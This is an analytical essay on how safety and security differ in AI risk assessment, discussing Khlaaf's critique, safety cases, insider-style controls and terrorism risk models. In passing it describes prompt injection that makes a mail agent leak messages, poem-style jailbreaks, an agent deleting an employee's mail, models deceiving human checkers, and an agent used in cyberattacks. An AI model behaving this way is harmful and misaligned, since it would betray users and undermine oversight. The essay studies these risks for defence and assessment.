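# Safety and security in AI risk: the distinction and how AI safety blurs it

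## What separates safety from security, and where AI harms fall

Safety engineering and security engineering both try to prevent harm involving technical systems. Safety engineers keep a system from harming people, the environment or assets, usually through unintended events. Security engineers protect a system, or what it guards, from deliberate harm. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), the term "AI safety" often covers both, so anyone assessing an AI system's risk, or judging someone else's assessment, must work out which of the two a particular claim is about.

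A chemical plant whose reactor needs a steady flow of cooling water illustrates the difference between safety and security. One night a bearing in the cooling pump wears through and the pump stops. On another night a saboteur gets into the control network and switches the pump off. The reactor heats up in the same way both times, and the people living downwind are in the same danger, but the work that might have prevented the mechanical failure would have done little to stop the saboteur.

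Engineers distinguish between hazard, threat and risk when they describe such events. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case a hot reactor with no coolant flowing. A threat is an adversary, or an action an adversary could take against a system, such as the saboteur or the command that stops the pump. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. AI researchers often use the three terms interchangeably, as Khlaaf (2023) complained in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

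The plant's engineers can use hazard analysis for the worn bearing. They list the dangerous conditions and trace each one back to its causes, or they go through the parts one by one and ask how each could fail and what would follow. Then they estimate how likely each failure is from the track record of similar pumps. Suppose this model fails on average once in 50,000 running hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that the pump fails within a year (8,760 hours) is 1 − e^(−8,760/50,000), or about 16%. The engineers rate the risk by weighing that likelihood against the severity of the outcome, and if the rating is too high, the plant buys a second pump. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, reproduce a common grid for these ratings from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. It has five levels of probability,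 four of severity, and a rating from low to high in each square.

Because a saboteur has no average time between failures, security engineers start with threat modelling: they ask who might attack, what the attackers want, what they can do and where they could get in. The engineers then usually defend three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. At the plant, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the control network's passwords, integrity means that nobody can improperly change the pump's settings, and availability means that the operators can always reach the controls. As Ruault and colleagues point out, nobody can prove a system secure, since nobody knows every attack in advance. Engineers can only build up enough confidence that the system would withstand an attack.

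Even a very good safety measure may not stop an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage, she attaches a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it from the message he receives and compares the two. But Eve can replace the message with her own version and compute a new checksum to match, and Bob's comparison will pass. A longer checksum would not prevent this. Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot produce without the secret key *k* that Alice and Bob share.

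Safety and security professionals sometimes want opposite things from the same component. Ruault and colleagues borrow an example from Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès, who surveyed work combining the two fields. In an accident, a building's doors should stay open so that people can get out, but they should stay shut against intruders, and the designer has to meet both requirements.

### Two tests for telling them apart

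People mostly use one of two tests to classify a harm as a safety or a security issue. The intent test depends on whether the harm was accidental or deliberate. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, applies it to everyone involved with an AI system. The issue is one of security if at least one of them is malicious, and one of safety otherwise. Under the direction test, a system has a safety problem if it harms its surroundings and a security problem if its surroundings harm it. Khlaaf defines the fields this way, as does Zhao (2026) in *此安全非彼安全*, an appeal to Chinese engineers to stop using the one word *anquan* for both. Zhao credits the short form of the test to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby and concedes that it is not a complete definition.

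In the chemical plant example, the tests of intent and direction lead to the same classification. The worn bearing is a safety problem on both tests because nobody intended the wear and the plant endangers the town. Sabotage is a security problem on both because the saboteur acts deliberately and from outside.

Intent and direction can classify the same event differently. If a flood ruins the pump, it is a safety matter by intent, because nobody intended it, but a security matter by direction, because the surroundings damaged the plant. Few people would call a flood a security problem, which suggests that direction alone doesn't fully capture the distinction. If a manager deliberately vents toxic gas over the town, it is a security matter by intent but a safety matter by direction, because the plant harmed its surroundings.

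*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) deals with the difficulty by using both distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, which give the framework its name. Crossing them produces a grid on which any definition of "safety" or "security" has a place. The paper maps the vocabularies of three industries onto it (the power grid, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks) and finds inconsistencies and overlaps. French usage is also inconsistent. Ruault and colleagues use *sûreté* for accidents and *sécurité* for malice, while people who regulate hazardous industrial sites in France do the reverse. The grid cannot settle who is right, but it is useful because placing a term on it requires people to specify what they mean.

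### Four AI harms on the grid

The table applies both tests to four ways in which an AI system can be involved in harm.

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A medical model gives wrong advice because of gaps in its training data | Safety: nobody meant harm | Safety: the system harms a patient |
| An outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads (prompt injection) | Security: the outsider means harm | Security: the outsider acts on the system |
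| A user deliberately employs a model to harm others (misuse) | Security: the user means harm | Safety: the harm runs from the system outwards |
| A system pursues ends that its developer did not intend (misalignment) | Unclear: it depends on whose intent counts | Safety: the harm runs from the system outwards |

Lin and colleagues use medical errors by AI systems as a standard example of a safety problem. Such an error is a safety problem only if no attacker caused it. If someone had poisoned the training data to skew the diagnoses, the patient might get the same wrong answer, but the hospital would have a security breach to investigate.

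Prompt injection can affect AI agents, which are models that act through tools, such as a program that reads and sends mail. As Rescorla explains, a layer of software around the model, called the wrapper, passes it the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with specially structured text that names a tool. The wrapper runs the tool without notifying the user and feeds the result back to the model, repeating this process until the job is done. Some of what the tools return may come from a stranger. For example, an email can contain text that causes the agent, when it summarises the message, to send the user's mail to an outsider. This breaches confidentiality and is a security problem by both tests.

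Rescorla also recounts an incident in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. Here too, a wrapper turned a model's text into an action, but there was no attacker, so by both tests this was a safety failure.

The tests give different results for misuse, which resembles the case of the manager at the gas valve. Both professions have a claim to misuse, but neither has tools that quite fit it. Hazard analysis does not normally account for an opponent who adapts. Protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability does not help much either, because a misuser may leave all three intact. For example, someone could download an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers the developer has published) from which others have already removed the trained refusals, and use it to write a phishing email without stealing anything from the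 system or breaking anything in it.

Neither of the formal definitions that Lin and colleagues propose covers that case. They define AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes, which excludes the phisher's deliberate harm. They define AI security as resilience against attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, but the phisher attacks somebody else. Their scheme therefore depends on the target of the attack as well as on intent, though it looks like a test of intent alone. Their discussion does place deliberate misuse under security, which is surely what they mean. They also speak of misuse "in a safety context", and their example is again the wrong medical advice. Calling that misuse hides the fact that nobody meant any harm.

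Safety standards have long covered another kind of misuse, which Zhao calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is closer to a driver relying too much on lane-keeping than to a deliberate attack. An assessor who reads that a safety analysis "covers misuse" should check which kind it covers.

A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is easier to classify in two steps. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and has perhaps added filters on its inputs and outputs. In the first step, a user gets past these defences, for example by rewriting a forbidden request as a poem, which works on a variety of models according to research that Rescorla cites. This harm runs inwards, from a person to the system's defences, and it is a security failure by both tests. In the second step, the user hurts someone with the model's answer. This harm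 runs outwards, and it is the kind that safety engineering aims to prevent. Zhao describes how security failures also lead to safety harms in older technology, where a cyberattack causes train brakes to fail or a medical device to give the wrong dose. Safety measures can also create security weaknesses. An emergency maintenance password, for example, gives an attacker something to steal.

Intent is also hard to establish. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and users learn to pressure them. Rescorla gives the example of someone who tells the chatbot that they will lose their job unless it helps. A person with bad intentions could type the same sentence, and no one could tell the two apart from the logs alone. Rescorla calls the line between safety and security "somewhat blurry" here.

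### When the adversary may be the system itself

Another approach groups risks by what drives them, because risks with a common driver tend to need similar countermeasures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses this grouping to set out how Google DeepMind means to handle artificial general intelligence, defined as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper covers only harm on the scale of humanity. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary and come from the complexity of the world, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from incentives and culture among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at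 fault.

This taxonomy settles the dispute over misuse by giving it a separate category. The categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help exfiltrate its weights, which is both misuse and misalignment. Prompt injection fits only loosely. They define misuse in one place by what the *user* tells the system to do and in another by what any human does with it, and an outsider who plants instructions in an email meets only the broader definition. Structural risks reveal a gap in the intent test, which would classify them as safety problems because there is no malicious actor. That label is of little use, because correcting one person's conduct or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm.

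Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They judge severe harm to be much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes aside. They may be right at the scale they have in mind, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic model has no reason to rank the risks the same way.

The intent test is hard to apply to misalignment. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the unintended causes of harm, and so classify them under safety, because neither the developer nor the user wanted the harm. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent, and plan for it as they would for an enemy. Both groups apply a test of intent, the first to the developer and user and the second to the AI system, but the test has no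 rule for choosing between them.

Shah and colleagues mostly sidestep the question of whether a machine can intend anything. They use "knowing" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a sort of instinct and harm the system makes no effort to conceal. Calling a system an adversary therefore describes how engineers should prepare and does not imply malice. In one of their examples, a system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong. Such an answer could match the medical model's honest error word for word. The two differ in what happened inside the model, which an assessor still cannot determine from the output.

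The direction test seems to do better, though its result depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the boundary is around the model, a misaligned agent that corrupts its owner's files is harming the system's surroundings, which is a safety problem. But if the boundary is around the company's whole computer network, the same agent is attacking the system from inside, which security engineers call an insider threat.

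Shah and colleagues use that idea for their second line of defence. They first try to train a model that does not pursue misaligned ends. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an "untrusted insider", limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the insider idea central to his argument to businesses in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), which explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment. He argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, a report for the news site The Next Web, stresses that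 Nadella means both closed and open-weight models, and that a provider's assurances do not relieve the company using the model of responsibility.

Companies already use these measures on powerful employees. They establish who is acting, limit their privileges, log what they do and contain the damage. Nadella insists that the controls sit outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that no program should be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He thinks having one model monitor another is useful but can end in "nested black boxes". An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task.

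This approach is attractive because nobody has to settle the question of intent first. A locked-down agent can do less damage whether it has misread a request, followed a planted instruction or pursued a goal of its own. Rescorla describes much the same approach, assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting what it can do, as current best practice for agents. Nadella gives no measurements to support his argument, though, and he runs a company that sells both AI services and tools for controlling them. Insider controls also restrict only what a model can access and which actions it can take, so they would not stop the medical model from giving a patient the wrong advice, which it can do without exceeding its permissions.

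## Checking what a claim of AI safety covers: Heidy Khlaaf's critique and the replies

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The definition therefore covered both a chatbot's error about a drug dose and a terrorist's use of the same chatbot. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among the critics who objected to dropping bias. That June the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a similar emphasis on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

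Such a change can easily leave out bias, because bias can occur without an attacker. Suppose a model scores benefit claims and wrongly gives disabled applicants lower scores. This is a safety problem by both intent and direction, and Khlaaf treats it as one. She lists age, disability, race and other protected characteristics among the things an assessor should consider for any AI system. An institute that looks only for security risks could test the same model thoroughly and never check how it treats disabled people.

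### What Khlaaf argued in 2023

Khlaaf mainly criticizes the merging of safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people want them to have. She also criticizes the merging of safety with security and, in later work, with capabilities, meaning what a model can do.

In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it. What those people want depends on their values, so Khlaaf regards "value alignment" as one type of system requirement. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do, including when it does exactly what its designers wanted. A self-driving car, the kind of system she uses as an illustration, might be required to keep to its lane at a steady speed. It could meet that requirement perfectly while driving into a stalled lorry. Engineers derive the rule that it must brake for obstacles by analysing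 the hazard. Showing that a system does what its developer intended therefore does not show that it is safe.

For the same reason, she objects to some AI researchers' definition of safety as the prevention of accidental failures. When the manager vents toxic gas over the town, the valve is working, so the harm does not come from an accidental failure.

Khlaaf argues that a risk assessment is needed however good the intent, because well-meant specifications still produce hazards nobody has explored. This is her answer to anyone who objects that a system with good values would avoid hurting people. It is a convincing reason not to accept alignment as a substitute for safety work. It gives less support to her further claim that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, because a system pursuing ends its developer did not intend is a hazard by her own definition.

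Khlaaf objects to using security methods to measure harm from AI. Some researchers had proposed paying outsiders to report harms from AI systems, as software companies pay for bug reports, and ranking the harms with DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats. She argues that such scores are subjective and that they rate individual vulnerabilities, when the problem may lie in the system's design. More basically, threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, so it is poorly suited to measuring the harm the system does to them. The benefits model marks people down without anyone breaking in, so it has no vulnerability to score, and a perfect firewall would not stop the harm.

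Khlaaf keeps threat modelling as part of a wider safety assessment, in which a threat can count as a kind of hazard. Engineers call this security-informed safety. At the chemical plant, the engineers would start from the reactor overheating and list everything that could cause it, including the worn bearing and the saboteur's command to the pump. Security engineers would then work out how someone could send that command, and their findings would feed back into the assessment of what could happen to the town.

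This kind of assessment needs a defined use. Khlaaf borrows a tool from the makers of self-driving cars, the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. For AI systems in general, she proposes five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm or attack could arrive, protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. Assessors should then repeat this for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying a generic vehicle.

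Khlaaf acknowledges that defining the use is not enough. Software engineers build confidence in a program through methods such as formal proofs and exhaustive testing. Many of these methods do not carry over to a trained model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

### "Safety revisionism" and the dispute over safety cases

Two years later, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) applied the criticism to military buyers. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West is its co-executive director. They use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and vocabulary with ill-defined alternatives, and they accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of doing this to speed up the adoption of AI.

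Their main example is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. They argue that a high score on general tasks does not establish that a system is fit to select targets or analyse intelligence, because those jobs have their own requirements and can go wrong in their own ways. They cite a *Washington Post* report about an Israeli military algorithm that used data from mobile-phone masts to predict how many civilians an attack might affect. No enemy had tampered with the algorithm, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or for children who had no phone. An assessor would find this flaw only by asking how officers were going to use the prediction. The case is good evidence that a system has to be assessed for its particular use, but it is not evidence against capability evaluations as such, since the algorithm was a special-purpose counting tool and the published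 account includes no general test that it had passed.

Khlaaf and Myers West also ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and leave public institutions to decide how much of it people should bear. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he took to be roughly the risk of everyday life. That limit may seem far too high, but regulators can debate it and engineers can design to meet it.

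The dispute about safety cases follows from this. In established practice, a safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The threshold is set first, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Suppose the chemical plant has an emergency cooling system that must start when the main pump stops. A regulator might require safety integrity level 2, one of four standard grades, which allows the emergency system to fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. The plant's safety case would set out the evidence that the system fails no more often than that.

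AI developers use the term "safety case" differently, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for its most capable models, uses a safety case to set the target for how robust a safeguard must be. They object that a safety case should substantiate a target, not produce one. Other developers refer to an "affirmative case" that a model will not autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has defined "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe", or specified how unlikely such an event has to be.

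The objection about order is sound. If a developer sets the target in the same document that shows the system meets it, the developer can choose a target the system already meets. Developers have a fair answer to the other complaint, because nobody yet knows how to supply the number. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that tolerable risk is hard to determine for these models because engineers cannot quantify their failures as they do for control equipment. A case that a model is too weak to help with some attack can still have a claim, an argument and evidence, which are the basic parts of a safety case. But it lacks an operating environment and a threshold that somebody else set. A reader who finds the term "safety case" in a company's policy should look for both before giving it the weight it would have at a nuclear plant.

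Military officials may not check what a safety claim covers. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that familiar words can mislead the people responsible for managing risk into approving systems that show only "a veneer of safety". They support this prediction mostly with evidence about process. Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to create a framework for evaluating such models, took the capability-evaluation approach and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But they also quote a senior official who was not misled, the US Navy's chief information officer, who found "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and did not recommend them for operational use.

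Khlaaf and Myers West also see political damage. In the same month as the British renaming, Vice President JD Vance said that building things such as reliable power plants would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Safety engineers have spent decades working to make power plants reliable. The two think Vance's contrast makes sense only to an audience that has come to associate "safety" with speculation about AI.

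### Replies from people who want a wider field

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer the most direct alternative in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They accept that safety and security are different objectives and want every risk framework to name both. They worry that loose wording could leave security out of regulation unintentionally. Academics may call for "AI safety" regulation with attacks in mind, while officials who are used to separating the fields write rules only about accidents. Something close to this happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022.

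Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the AI industry. In Meta's report on its Llama 2 model, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A word count is a crude measure, since a company can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. But Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom include a systematic examination of how the models stand up to adversaries.

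The label can also affect who is liable. If a company releases a model with no safeguards and someone is harmed, an American court could find the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, Qi and colleagues think the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. A developer may therefore have a financial reason to describe a failure as an attack.

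Khlaaf's security-informed safety and this proposal largely agree, but they differ over jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research used to point out that the bomb-making instructions it extracted were naive and impractical. An assessor who starts from harm would give such a jailbreak a low rating. Qi and colleagues still count it as a security failure, because the safeguard is part of the system and an attacker has broken it. They argue for practising the defence before attackers can extract anything more dangerous from models. Khlaaf's list of assets includes confidentiality and integrity, so a careful assessor could record the broken safeguard under her scheme too. But the assessor could easily give it a low rating and forget it, and the rating would go out of date with the next model.

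Safety engineers do not all agree with Khlaaf either. Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, wrote in 2024 about the expanding range of potential harms from AI. In 2025, they and several colleagues proposed a form of safety case for general-purpose models that keeps the traditional attention to context and also covers the new hazards of very capable models. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise that the proposal tries to make general arguments easier to verify, but they criticise it for having no concrete risk thresholds and for letting "AI advisors" decide what risk is acceptable. They also say that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, so their first criticism applies to almost any proposal that could be published now.

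The developer of a general-purpose model can object to assessment by use on more practical grounds, because nobody can specify how the model will be used. People will put it to work in law firms, clinics and warehouses the developer has never heard of. Khlaaf replies that the difficulty of assessing a model for every conceivable task is no reason to postpone assessing it for the task at hand. A hospital can assess the diagnostic tool it is about to install, whatever the underlying model does elsewhere. This seems right for accidents, and it gives the assessment to people who know how the tool will be used.

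Her method is less satisfactory for misuse, because it calls for an assessment of each intended use, and writing phishing emails with a downloaded model is not an intended use. No hospital or law firm will assess that risk. Only the developer can do so before release, and it has to begin by asking what the model could help somebody do, which is a capability evaluation. Khlaaf and Myers West do grant that bringing systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive. One example they cite is a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models, on which Khlaaf was the lead author.

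### Whether dangerous capabilities are speculative

Khlaaf's argument about terms often comes with the claim that the dangerous capabilities in question are speculative, but it doesn't depend on that claim. Someone could think that models are about to become extremely dangerous and still agree that a capability score is not a safety case.

Khlaaf and Myers West state this premise in the 2025 paper, where they call such capabilities unverifiable and write that the neural networks behind current models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". Khlaaf applied similar reasoning to a classifier (a filter that detects particular kinds of text) that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a summary of her remarks, she calls the company's promise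 "security theater". She says a model is only as good as its training data, so one that never saw nuclear secrets cannot reveal them.

Her public statements in 2026 combine the argument with the premise. The notes to her podcast interview, Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*, describe an industry that promotes "sham" safety benchmarks, whose numbers are meaningless at best and at worst prove that today's models are unsafe. In November she told *WIRED* which concerns she considers real and which are "unsubstantiated extinction claims", in the words of AI Now Institute's *Press* page, and pointed to risk assessment as a field with its own rigorous methods. She and her colleague Boyan Milanov have also questioned whether AI agents can ever be fit for safety-critical use, in work published by the AI Now Institute.

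The premise is now out of date for cyberattacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to attack around thirty organisations at once, with AI doing about 80–90% of the work. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion without human help.

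Such capabilities are now hard to call unverifiable. A simulated intrusion either reaches its goal or fails, and testers can run it again. A simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one with people defending it, but the 2025 operation had real targets. Because an intruder can succeed with known techniques, neither case settles whether a model can go beyond its training data, and assessors of misuse do not need to wait for an answer. The two cases provide less evidence about nuclear weapons, because a designer needs materials and experimental measurements that reasoning alone cannot produce. They also do not show that AI will cause human extinction.

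Khlaaf's argument about terms mostly holds, and the April test illustrates it. The test showed a striking capability but harmed nobody, because the networks were simulated. To judge the risk, an assessor would need to know who could use such a model, against which systems, and with what consequences. The test also doesn't show whether the same models give sound advice about drug doses. But anyone who assesses misuse can no longer leave out capability evaluations because the capabilities are supposedly imaginary.

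### Four questions to put to a safety claim

AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises the use of language models to write licensing documents for nuclear plants. This use is a good test case for checking what a claim of AI safety covers. For example, a supplier might offer such a tool and claim that its model is safe because it refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing.

- Harm to whom? The refusals protect people whom a malicious user might attack. A bad licensing document endangers people who live near the reactor, and the supplier's figure does not concern them.
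- In what use? The testers typed dangerous requests into the model. The buyer wants it to summarise hazard analyses, where the likelier failure is a plausible sentence with a wrong failure rate in it. The model would have no reason to refuse to write that sentence.
- With or without an adversary? The buyer needs both answers. An engineer may trust the draft too readily, and an outsider may plant instructions in a file that the model reads. The 99% covers neither.
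- Against what threshold? A refusal rate is a measurement. It becomes evidence of safety only when someone has said what rate is good enough, and the buyer should ask who said so and on what grounds. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, does not fill the gap. Khlaaf points out that people often confuse such management frameworks with an assessment of the system itself.

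A usable claim would be more detailed. The supplier might claim that when the tool drafts a named type of document for review by a qualified engineer, fewer than one document in some stated number reaches the regulator with an error that affects safety. The supplier might add that the regulator chose that number and that the figure holds even if someone has tampered with the source files. The supplier could estimate most of this by running the tool on old documents and counting the errors, but that test can't predict how often someone will tamper with future documents.

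## Estimating the risk when someone intends the harm

To estimate the risk of an accident, engineers multiply how often a harm occurs by how severe it is, and a regulator compares the result with a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives two examples of how strict these thresholds can be. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 for each year that a plant runs, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

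Engineers meet such limits with protective equipment whose failure rate they know. Safety integrity levels grade this equipment, and each level allows a tenth of the failure rate of the level below it. A system at level 4, the strictest, may fail on only 0.001% to 0.01% of the occasions when a plant needs it. That is a hundredth of the rate allowed for the chemical plant's emergency cooling, which is at level 2. Engineers can also stack barriers. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands.

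Barriers are not always independent, even without an attacker. For example, one technician may have miscalibrated both. If 1% of each barrier's failures come from a cause the two share, they fail together about once in 100,000 demands, roughly ten times as often as the one in a million we get by multiplying their failure rates. An attacker can make joint failure much more likely still. If both barriers run the same software and a saboteur finds a flaw in it, the saboteur can switch off both at will, and the one-in-a-million figure can't be used to predict when that will happen.

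### What the British nuclear regulator quantifies

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses numerical risk estimates in its safety decisions but leaves security out of that method. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that in security the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary", whose planned and deliberate acts are not amenable to numerical estimation "in the way that many safety concerns are". Its inspectors take a qualitative approach based on four factors:

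- the government's current assessment of threats, from inside and outside the industry
- how attractive and how vulnerable each target is
- the characteristics of the nuclear material, the facilities and the activities there
- the harm that a criminal or unauthorised act could do

This position allows that numbers can sometimes help with security. ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024), published five months earlier, considers whether nuclear sites could use software to evaluate their physical protection. The software works from measurements such as how well a sensor detects intruders, how long a barrier delays them and how fast a guard can run over different surfaces. An analyst can simulate many routes of attack and compare the results with and without an extra fence. A panel of experts from the regulator and the industry supported using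 such software as an optional addition to older methods, provided the code and data have been validated.

The panel assumed that an attack would happen, so it set the probability of attack at 1. It also took the attackers from the "design basis threat", the official description of the adversary that a site must plan for. ONR therefore accepts figures for how well defences perform against a specified attacker, without an estimate of how likely the attack is. This is sensible for a site that has to be defended anyway, but less helpful to a government deciding whether to spend its next million pounds on a reactor or a railway station, because both would be given the same probability of attack.

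### When attackers respond to the defence

American analysts, who had to compare many possible targets, often split the risk of an attack into three factors:

Risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × consequence if it succeeds

They usually call these factors threat, vulnerability and consequence, although "threat" here means a probability and not an adversary.

Suppose saboteurs divide their attacks evenly between the chemical plant and a waterworks. They succeed 50% of the time at the plant and 10% of the time at the waterworks, so 30% of all attacks succeed. The government then hardens the plant until only 5% of attacks there succeed. If the saboteurs keep dividing their attacks evenly, the overall success rate will fall to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.5%. But if they notice the improvement and all move to the waterworks, the rate will be 10%, a third higher than with an even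 split. Hardening the plant would still have been worthwhile, since the rate was 30% before, but spending more on it would achieve nothing while all the attacks are on the waterworks.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula partly because it ignores correlations among its factors and cannot be used to find the best way to divide a budget. He recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. In the example, that method gives the 10% figure from the start.

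In the same year, a committee of the US National Research Council made a similar criticism of the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from a group's decision to attack through to the casualties. Experts had assigned probabilities to the branches, including those where terrorists choose a target or a pathogen. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee objected that this treats a terrorist's decision as a random event that doesn't depend on the damage the attack would do. It wanted models that derive attackers' likely choices from their goals. It also advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

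*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which committee members wrote separately from the committee, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. It argues that experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because any scenario described in enough detail has a small probability, and an analyst can add up the probabilities of the scenarios. The committee's point about choice is stronger, because a terrorist can move to another branch of the tree when a defender closes one off.

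Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. They considered expected loss a useful first indicator of risk. An analyst who expects saboteurs to switch targets can include that expectation in the estimate.

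Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers act on their own information, which may be better than the defender's. In one of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender's budget can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis would lead the defender to spend the whole budget on stopping it. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether plan B will work, and switch to plan A if it won't. In that case, defending only against plan B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

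Past data can even rank the weaknesses in the wrong order. Brown and Cox invented these records of two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B than with A. B looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made most of the attempts with it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If every attacker switched to B and each group kept its current success rate with B, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

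The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of methods for assessing terrorism risk, objects that some of this criticism assumes attackers know the defenders' probabilities. That is a fair objection to examples in which attackers read the risk assessment, but the example of plans A and B works even if the assessment stays secret. The review also argues that a qualitative assessment is a prior, meaning a belief about likelihood held before seeing more data. This seems right, because an inspector who rates one nuclear site as more attractive to terrorists than another has judged likelihood without writing down a number.

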